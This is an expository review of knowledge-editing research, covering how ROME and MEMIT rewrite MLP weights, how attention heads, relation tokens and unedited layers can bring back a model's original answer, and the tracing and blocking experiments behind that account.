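# How attention heads and other recall routes bring back original facts after edits to a language model's MLP layers

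## How a language model recalls a fact and what an MLP edit changes

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Presidents and chief executives change after a model's training text ends, and retraining a large model for every correction would cost far too much. Editing methods instead alter only a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

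Much of this work follows the pattern of two methods from 2022, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT, which are still standard points of comparison. For example, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on undoing edits, runs its experiments on ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that limits each update to directions chosen to avoid disturbing other facts. All three methods update only MLP layers, one of the two kinds of component in a transformer, and leave the other, attention, unchanged (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, 2025). This matters because an edited model can score almost perfectly on the usual tests and still return to the old answer in some contexts, as Xie, Cao and colleagues showed in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025).

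Researchers in this field split a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef et al., 2026) uses the example of Marie Curie (subject), discovered (relation) and radium (answer). Given the prompt "Marie Curie discovered", the unedited model continues with "radium", the original answer, and the edited model should continue with "krypton", the new answer. The new answer is deliberately false because the model is unlikely to give a false answer before the edit, which makes it easier to tell whether the edit caused the change.

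### Inside a transformer layer

A language model cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, the two older models behind much of the early evidence. At every token position, each layer does the same simple thing:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at that position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP layer. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) that this additive structure lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of single components. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at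 the last token of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It uses its query and key matrices to score each position up to and including the current one, and these scores determine where the information comes from. Its value and output matrices transform the vectors at those positions, and the head adds the weighted result to the residual stream. A layer contains many heads, and a(l) is the sum of their outputs. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) builds on this fact. In the example, "discovered" is at the final position, so anything specific to Marie Curie has to arrive there through attention.

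An MLP layer works on each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, its output is

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the incoming vector, W_in expands it into a longer list of activations, σ is a nonlinear function, and W_out turns those activations back into a vector of the original size. Many current models add a third, gating matrix, but W_out keeps its place, and it is W_out that ROME and MEMIT rewrite.

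*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the account of factual recall that most earlier work supports. In this account, attention in the first layers gathers the pieces of the name into the last subject token, here the end of "Curie". MLP layers in the lower part of the model then add information about the person at that position, in a process called subject enrichment. Information about the relation reaches the final position, and the model retrieves the requested answer, "radium", mostly through attention heads in the upper layers.

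### Why ROME edits an MLP layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a technique they named causal tracing to choose where to edit the model. They ran each prompt normally and saved every internal vector, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one layer and one position, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

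Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the last subject token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time. At that token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

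These are averages, and the same paper reports exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The split between components also looks less clear in other models. Liu and colleagues repeated the tracing on Qwen2.5-7B and found strong effects from attention in roughly the first five layers. They take this as a sign that attention also stores facts, but heads that only assemble the subject's name could produce the same pattern.

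### The ROME update

ROME treats W_out as a store of keys and values. A key k is the list of activations that enters the matrix, and a value v is the vector that comes out. If K holds many keys as columns and V holds the matching values, training has left the model with a matrix W such that WK ≈ V. The task is to find a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk∗ = v∗ for one new pair while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

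Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- W is the original output matrix of the chosen MLP layer, and Ŵ is the edited one.
- k∗ is the key for the subject, Marie Curie.
- v∗ is the value that should lead to the new answer, krypton.
- C = KKᵀ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia.
- Λ is the gap between the desired value and the present one, scaled so that the constraint holds exactly.
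- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

The original weights satisfy WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint changes this to ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row.

To obtain k∗, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after several short random prefixes and averages the activations at the last subject token. The model processes text from left to right and that token comes before "discovered", so k∗ identifies Marie Curie but not the relation, which enters only through v∗. To find v∗, ROME uses gradient descent to adjust the MLP layer's output at the last subject token until the model predicts "krypton", with a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "Marie Curie is a". In GPT-2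 XL, ROME edits layer 18.

The value v∗ is therefore a vector that yields "krypton" once the layers above, including their attention heads, have processed it. It is not a self-contained record of the new fact, and the optimisation guarantees that output only for contexts like those it used.

### How MEMIT spreads the change

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads the edit over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector δ that would produce the new answer if added to the residual stream at the last subject token in the top layer of the range. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest. In GPT-J, layer 3 receives a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 receives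 the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

For each layer the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of all the facts in the batch, R holds the changes in value that this layer should supply, and C₀ plays the role of C, with a weight that sets how strongly the method protects old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) locates the main difference from ROME in the constraint. ROME forces the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together, which lets it fit a whole batch in one calculation. Most later methods also edit several layers, according to *SUIT* (2025).

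### When the edit takes effect

The ROME formula also shows what happens when the edited layer receives some other key k. Multiplying out gives

Ŵk = Wk + β(v∗ − Wk∗), with β = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The layer returns its old output plus a fraction β of the correction, where β depends on how closely the key k matches k∗. If k equals k∗, β is 1 and the edit applies in full. If the two keys have nothing in common under this measure, β is 0 and the layer behaves as it did before the edit.

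*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the match holds when the prompt changes, using a normalised version of the same quantity in LLaMA-2. Rephrasing the subject ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally cut the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4. With 512 tokens of unrelated text added, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. ROME's success rate was 100% on the original prompt, 61% with a rephrased subject, 13% with a shuffled one and about 90% with the added text.

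Shuffling the names is a harsh test because a scrambled name no longer clearly refers to anyone. The long-context result is more informative. Edits mostly survived even where the match had weakened, so part of the correction is often enough. A model that fails to produce the new answer has also not necessarily returned to the original one. Still, the study gives a concrete reason why an edit can weaken without any change to the weights. Yan and colleagues describe editing as additive because it sets a new value against old knowledge that remains in place.

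### How researchers score an edit

Most of the experiments use CounterFact, a dataset that came out with ROME. It contains 21,919 records, each with a true fact, a false new answer, two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about related subjects. Three scores are standard:

- **Efficacy** tests the edited prompt itself. On CounterFact an edit succeeds if the new answer has a higher probability than the original one.
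- **Generalization** applies the same test to the paraphrases.
- **Specificity** checks that neighbours keep their answers. Pierre Curie also discovered radium, so "Pierre Curie discovered" should still favour "radium".

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0%, 96.4% and 75.4%. The last figure is specificity, which was 78.1% before any edit. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%, while ROME, applied one fact after another, fell to about 50% on all three. The test is lenient, because the model only has to give "krypton" a higher probability than "radium", and "krypton" need not be the most probable next word. Other benchmarks, such as the question-answering set zsRE, do require that.

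High scores also do not show what an edit has changed. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that a model edited to place Anaxagoras in linguistics should also complete "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist", and that simple paraphrases do not test this. The paper also used ROME to change the verb after "the authors" from "are" to "is", but the change did not carry over to "the pilots". It argues that MLP edits alter somewhat brittle patterns of word choice, and that calling these patterns stored knowledge goes too far.

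### Tools for looking inside

Besides causal tracing, three techniques recur in the evidence on recall.

**Attention knockout** stops one position from drawing on another by setting the attention between them to zero at chosen layers. Geva and colleagues introduced it for factual recall, usually blocking several neighbouring layers at once, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. This shows which connections the answer depends on, whereas causal tracing finds vectors that are enough to restore an answer.

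**The logit lens** takes a vector from partway through the model and converts it into word scores, using the step that normally follows the last layer. If "radium" ranks high at layer 30, the vector there contains information pointing to radium. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may still overwrite this information, and that the model may use information that doesn't show up as a top-ranked word.

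**Ablation** means setting a component's output to zero and recording what changes. A large drop in the answer's probability shows that the prediction depended on the component. A small drop is harder to interpret, because later layers can partly compensate for the missing output.

### What the edit leaves in place

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changes one matrix in one of the model's 48 layers. MEMIT changes the corresponding matrix in several layers. Everything below the edit computes exactly what it did before. The weights above the edit are also unchanged, but their inputs may differ, so the scores that attention heads there assign to each position can shift.

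The original answer could therefore survive in attention heads that still map Marie Curie to radium, in the processing of "discovered" and other relation tokens, or in MLP layers outside the edited range. Hochman and colleagues support this possibility with their finding that, for most of the facts they examined in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least one alternative set of layers could produce the same answer as the usual set. Holmov and colleagues point out that if recall is so redundant, it is surprising that changing one layer works at all. To explain why some edits succeed and others fail, we need to know which unedited parts can still produce "radium" and under what conditions they override the edit.

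## Blocking experiments: where the answer is read out

The three-step account of recall (subject enrichment, arrival of the relation, extraction by attention heads) comes from experiments by Geva and colleagues in 2023. It is still the standard account, although Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, note that later work has split the retrieval step into several mechanisms whose contributions add up. The last step matters most for editing because the attention heads that read out the answer are not changed by ROME and MEMIT.

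The researchers studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using CounterFact prompts that each model already completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". When an answer had several tokens, they looked only at the first, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

### Blocking attention to the final position

Attention knockout works on a head's scores. The head converts its score s for each position into weights that add up to 1:

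w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

To block position j, the researchers set s_j to −∞, which makes that position's weight zero and raises the weights of the others. They did this in every head across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model. The block applied only to attention from the final position, so the other tokens still exchanged information as usual.

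Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest falls in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which the researchers treated as the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest falls in lower layers. In the example, the final position receives information from the relation ("is owned") before it receives information from the subject ("Beats Music").

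The researchers also blocked every subject token except one. When the last subject token was blocked, the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. When only that token was left unblocked, the prediction usually stayed the same. ROME writes its correction at this position, which helps explain why a change at a single token can redirect the answer.

These drops are partly a side effect of blocking the first token. GPT-style models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, so blocking it hurts the prediction. When the first token was left unblocked, the drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% from blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The two peaks did not move, so the evidence for their order is stronger than the evidence for the percentages.

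The method can also miss a route, because information may reach the final position in layers below the blocked window or pass through a token that remains unblocked. When the researchers blocked attention to the relation one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, they found no significant difference, probably because several layers carry that information.

### Whether the relation always arrives first

A different kind of intervention gives the same order in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the vector at the final position from one prompt into another. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France is copied into a prompt about the capital of France and the model answers "French", the vector already determines the relation. Copying between prompts about different countries tests whether the vector determines the subject.

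At the final position, the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did in two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. Information about the subject was already present in earlier layers, but at the subject's own token. Copying the vector there in the early layers changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for the vector at the final position. The prompts were short and included plurals and past tenses as well as facts, so the exact layers may not apply to ordinary questions.

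Blocking experiments on other models give less clear-cut results. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall in several languages, marked the relation tokens by hand instead of counting every non-subject token as one, and found that relation and subject information both moved in layers 10 to 20. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested three multilingual models. Non-subject tokens remained important into the later layers in all three, and two had both an early and a late peak.

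Fierro and colleagues concluded that blocking alone could not show which path the relation takes. When they copied final-position vectors between prompts, as Agarwal later did, the relation again appeared before the answer. The disagreement may therefore come from the blocking method, since non-subject tokens can carry more than the relation, including information about the subject that they picked up earlier.

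### Subject enrichment

The vector at the last subject token changes a great deal before the final position draws on it. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this token at each layer and took the 50 highest-ranked words. Leaving out common words, they counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In both models the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

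Little of this was present in the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Their average gave a share of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

To find the source, the researchers zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL cut the share at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

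This is good evidence that early MLP layers supply most of the related words, but a related word is not necessarily a fact about the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure also does not require the list to include the correct answer. Enrichment is spread over many layers, which matters for editing because the layers below a ROME edit have already added some of the related words.

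### Attribute extraction

The researchers next asked which component puts the answer at the final position. They applied the logit lens separately to each layer's attention output and MLP output at that position, and counted an "extraction event" whenever the top word was the model's eventual answer.

In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and MLP layers did so for 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer in an average of 2.15 layers per prompt, compared with 0.38 for MLP layers, so the model often writes the same answer more than once.

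Blocking shows what attention needs for this. The percentages give the share of prompts with at least one extraction event in an attention output:

| Tokens hidden from the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All other tokens, including the final one | 31.5% | 45.6% |

Extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt, but it still occurs in more than a quarter of prompts when the subject is hidden. In some of these cases, the model may be predicting the answer from the wording alone. In others, it may be using information that had already spread to other tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies heads that extract the answer from relation tokens, some of which already contain information about the subject.

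The heads select the answer from the subject's vector even when it isn't prominent there. At extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector and first in the attention output. The heads also depend on what the MLP layers add to the vector. When the researchers gave the attention layers an early version of the vector, from before most of the enrichment, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

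Models differ in how much of the extraction attention does. Fierro and colleagues found that in the two multilingual models closest in design to GPT, late MLP layers played a prominent part in most languages, and often did more than repeat an answer that attention had already supplied. Attention still dominated for English prompts. After an edit, the original answer could therefore also come from late MLP layers.

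### Answer mappings in head weights

A head could fetch "Apple" for Beats Music because the MLP layers have placed Apple-related information in the vector, or because the head's own weights turn "Beats Music" into "Apple". To look for the second possibility, Geva and colleagues read the weights directly. If a head attends to a token t, the degree to which it promotes a word u is roughly

score(t → u) = e_uᵀ W_OV e_t

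Here e_t and e_u are the embeddings of the two tokens, and W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The researchers counted a match if the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring words for any of the subject's tokens.

Of the extraction events, 30.2% in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J had a matching head. (The extraction rate with the subject hidden is also 30.2%, by coincidence.) The matches in GPT-2 XL involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. One head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to a group of words that includes "Apple", "Macintosh" and "MacBook".

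The reading is approximate. In a running model, the head receives a vector that dozens of layers have altered, not the plain embedding of "iPod". The formula also leaves out the query and key matrices, which determine whether the head attends to the token, and it has no term for the relation, so "iPod" gets the same scores in every prompt. A match shows that the weights give the right word a high score, but not that the model used this mapping to answer.

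Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, later tested such readings against behaviour. They scored every head in six models on 20 kinds of word pairs, such as country and capital, and compared the scores with the heads' outputs on text. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but 0.46 for products and their companies and 0.44 for works and their locations, so the weights predict a head's behaviour less well for some kinds of facts.

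The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. This is much stronger evidence than a match in the weights, because it shows that the model needed those heads to name capitals. Accuracy often fell less in Llama 3.1 models. The test also removes a whole type of fact at once, so it doesn't show whether one head holds the answer for one country.

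Some of the mappings depend on part of a name rather than on the individual subject. In GPT-2 XL, one head links "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam". This gives the right city for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, but it would give the same city for many other people. Another head links "Sven" to "Swedish". In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and judged that 510 probably rest on such shortcuts. For 365 prompts, the subject had so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

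They therefore built separate sets of prompts for memorised facts, shortcuts and guesses. For memorised facts, the results again pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP layers at the final position became critical. The 2023 results thus average over different processes. This matters for editing because an edit can change what the model outputs for one person called Sven, but a general link between "Sven" and "Swedish" applies to every other Sven too, so a method designed to protect unrelated facts is likely to preserve it.

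### Early attention in Qwen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed prompts. They looked at the last subject token, so their results concern how the subject's vector is built, not the upper heads that read from it.

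Causal tracing gave the familiar result for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 3.2 1B, with the strongest effects in early MLP layers. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model built on it, the early attention layers stood out. The researchers then repeated the restoration while holding either the attention output or the MLP output at its noise-damaged value, in the layers where each had its most concentrated effect. They measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

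| Model | Attention held back | MLP held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

In this test, the Qwen-based models depend on MLP layers at least as much as GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They rely more on a third experiment, in which they set outputs to zero across five layers and counted the related words in the subject's vector. Removing early attention in Qwen lowered the count substantially. They conclude that these models store many facts in early attention and that editing methods should target it.

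The evidence supports only the weaker claim that early attention is important in Qwen. If these heads prepare the input for the MLP layers, removing them will also remove the related words, wherever the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-J while developing MEMIT. Early attention had a strong effect, but blocking it changed little, and they suggested that the heads were assembling the subject's name.

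That explanation does not fully fit Qwen. Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects, which need no assembling, and early attention still stood out. The heads could prepare the token in some other way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a case in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first attention layer alone had an effect of 0.24, restoring the next eight MLP layers alone had an effect of 0.78, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. This is what one would expect if the MLP layers look up the fact using what attention has written. LLaDA is a different kind of model, so this result only suggests what might happen in Qwen.

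Other work also makes Qwen look less exceptional. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B and found that the main early site was in the MLP layers at the last subject token, as in Llama 3, with early attention secondary. Liu and colleagues also traced this Qwen model and found strong MLP effects in the middle layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found early effects from both attention and MLP layers at the subject's tokens in every language model it tested.

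The split does not consistently follow model family either. In the third experiment, LLaMA 3.2 3B behaved more like Qwen, and the results for the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen were inconsistent. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained which models rely on early attention.

### How a head could bring back the original answer

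Suppose a head in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL helps to produce "radium" after "Marie Curie discovered". Before any edit, its contribution from the last subject token is w W_OV x, where w is the attention weight and x is the vector it receives from "Curie". A ROME edit at layer 18 changes that vector by some amount d. If we ignore normalisation and hold w fixed, the head now contributes

w W_OV (x + d) = w W_OV x + w W_OV d

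The first term is exactly what the head contributed before the edit. The model gives the new answer if the second term and the changes in other components together outweigh the first term. ROME's search for the new value may find a d that cancels the push towards "radium", but its objective only requires a high probability of "krypton".

The same equation suggests that when a rephrased subject weakens the key match, the second term will usually shrink, while the head's original mapping remains available. If early attention in Qwen does store facts, it is another source of the original answer that the edit does not change.

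Other findings from the same experiments suggest that edits hold. The upper heads depend heavily on the enriched vector at the last subject token, which the edit changes. On the original prompt, those heads also help to produce "krypton", because ROME fits its new value to them. So a head whose weights favour "radium" could be harmless after an edit if the new signal is strong enough.

We cannot determine from the blocking experiments which of these effects is stronger, because Geva and colleagues, Elhelo and Geva, and Choe and colleagues all studied recall in models whose facts they had not edited. They identified components that an intact model uses to give its answer, but an edited model may revert to the original fact through different components. To show that a head restores "radium", researchers would have to edit the fact, find a prompt on which "radium" returns, and check whether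 switching off that head brings back "krypton".

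## Tracing experiments: what relation tokens contribute

In the three-step account of recall, the relation determines which property of the subject the upper heads extract. Later experiments suggest that relation tokens also promote certain answers directly, regardless of the subject. In "Marie Curie discovered", for example, the word "discovered" on its own makes things that people discover more likely. ROME and MEMIT apply their edits at the subject, so this effect could remain after an edit.

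### How partial contributions add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda argue that a model reaches its answer by adding several contributions, many of them too weak or too vague to determine the answer alone. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 prompts covering ten relations. One prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt, they listed other facts about the subject, such as "Rome", and other possible answers for the relation, such as "Albania".

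Their method is called direct logit attribution. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head and MLP layer. (This treats the last normalisation step as multiplication by a fixed number.) The researchers then divided each head's term among the tokens that the head draws on. The contribution of one head, from position j, to the logit of word t is

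c_j(t) = u_tᵀ w_j W_OV x_j / s

- u_t is the vector that the model uses to score word t at the output.
- w_j (the attention weight on position j) and W_OV are as in the earlier formulas for a head.
- x_j is the normalised vector at position j.
- s is the scaling factor at the final position.

Adding c_j over the subject's tokens gives the subject's share of the head's contribution, and adding it over the relation's tokens gives the relation's share. For a given relation, the researchers classed a head as a subject head if the subject's share of the correct answer's logit was, on average, more than ten times the relation's share. They classed it as a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's, and as a mixed head otherwise. They call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

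Subject heads extract facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. One promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks which country he is from. Relation heads promote many possible answers, in similar proportions for every subject. MLP layers at the final position also do this. When the prompt asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output gave the highest scores to "Niger", "Burk" (the start of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia".

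A mixed head in layer 22 adds contributions from the relation tokens and the subject tokens. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The subject tokens contribute 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word. "Basketball" therefore ranks first in the head's total output with 1.43, and "games" ranks second with 1.35.

Across all the prompts, MLP layers supplied 30% of the correct answer's logit, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. They also understate the subject's importance, because a relation head that adds the same amount to every country raises the score of "Italy" without helping the model choose Italy over Spain.

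The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the output while later components still received that group's output as usual. This prevents later layers from compensating for the loss. The table shows how much the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, rose for three of the relations:

| Prompt asks for | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
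|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Sport of an athlete | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Main nutrient of a food | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For landmarks, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, meaning the typical probability of the right country fell from about 60% to under 2%. For nutrients, removing them hardly mattered. An edit at the subject may therefore compete with strong support from the relation for some kinds of fact and with very little for others.

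*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL using a different method. It trained a second model to generate texts that produce nearly the same output from a given head. If the texts are all about Canada but involve different relations, the head's output carries information about the subject and not the relation. Of 25 heads in the upper half of the model, six carried almost only information about the relation and five almost only information about the subject. The other 14 carried different information depending on the prompt.

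Huang and colleagues point out that addition could also explain the extraction events that Geva and colleagues reported. Those events came from the combined output of a whole attention layer, which could rank "Apple" first because one head promotes words related to the product and another promotes names of companies. Neither head would have to use the relation to pick out a fact about the subject. However, 25 heads are a small sample, and Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt required a country or city as the answer.

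### A worked example with invented numbers

The logits in this example are invented. They show how an edit can succeed on one prompt and fail on another when only one contribution changes. Suppose a ROME edit has changed what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton, and the contributions at the final position are as follows:

| Source (invented logits) | "radium" | "krypton" |
|---|---|---|
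| Heads drawing on the edited subject | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Heads drawing on "discovered" | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| MLP layers at the final position | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 9.0 |

"Krypton" leads by 2.5. If these were the only two possible answers, it would have a probability of about 92%.

Suppose the same prompt follows a long, unrelated passage, and the heads drawing on the subject contribute only 40% as much as before. They now add 0.4 to "radium" and 2.4 to "krypton". The other rows stay the same, so the totals are 5.9 and 5.4. "Radium" leads by 0.5 and has a probability of about 62%, even though the edited weights haven't changed.

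More generally, let E be the new answer's lead among the heads that draw on the edited subject, and let U be the original answer's lead among all other sources. If a fraction f of the subject's contribution survives in the new context, the edit holds as long as

fE > U

Here E is 5 and U is 2.5, so the edit fails once the subject's contribution falls below half its original strength.

This only works if U is greater than zero. If the unedited sources supported both elements equally, a weaker subject contribution would shrink the lead of "krypton" but not reverse it. Additive recall can therefore cause reversion only if some unedited source supports the original answer more strongly. For example, "radium" might be a more common word after "discovered", or the vector at "discovered" might already contain information about Marie Curie from layers below the edit.

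In real prompts, a weaker key match can shrink ROME's correction and shift the subject's own contribution back towards "radium". The edit can then fail even if the relation contributes nothing. A new context can also change the other rows. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that a date in the prompt affects the answer both through the subject's tokens and directly at the final position, and that the combined effect is roughly the sum of the two. For questions about which sports team a person belonged to, the route through the subject accounted for only 20% to 46% of the combined effect. Added context can therefore change an answer without passing through the vector that ROME edits.

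Chughtai and colleagues did not edit any facts, so their results do not show how large U is in an edited model.

### Adding noise to the relation

In the example, "discovered" is both the only relation token and the final position. The same overlap makes it hard to interpret the most direct tracing study of relations, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*. (This is a different team from the one that traced Qwen2.5-7B.) They repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues but added the noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject. For each MLP or attention output that they restored, they calculated:

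indirect effect = P(answer | noisy relation, restored output) − P(answer | noisy relation)

The table gives the effect in percentage points, averaged over facts and layers:

| Position restored | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Subject tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01–0.02 |
| First and middle relation tokens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01–0.02 |
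| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The last relation token clearly has the largest effect in the two GPT models. It also has the largest effect in Llama-2, but that effect is tiny.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation mainly at the last relation token. In their prompts, however, this is also the last token of the input, from which the model predicts the answer. Any information about the subject or the relation that the model uses to answer has to reach that position, so restoring outputs there should help wherever the information came from. The experiment therefore cannot separate the role of the relation's last word from the role of the final position.

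Prompts in which the relation appears earlier would separate the two better. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used prompts that first state a false fact and then ask the model to complete the statement again. In a model with more layers than GPT-2 small, the tokens of the first relation, especially its last one, seemed to influence the true answer most. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, information about the true answer was strongest at the subject. The larger model's result suggests that the effect isn't always limited to the end of the prompt. But the model also predicts how the first statement will end at the last token of the first relation, so that token may already hold the true answer for that reason.

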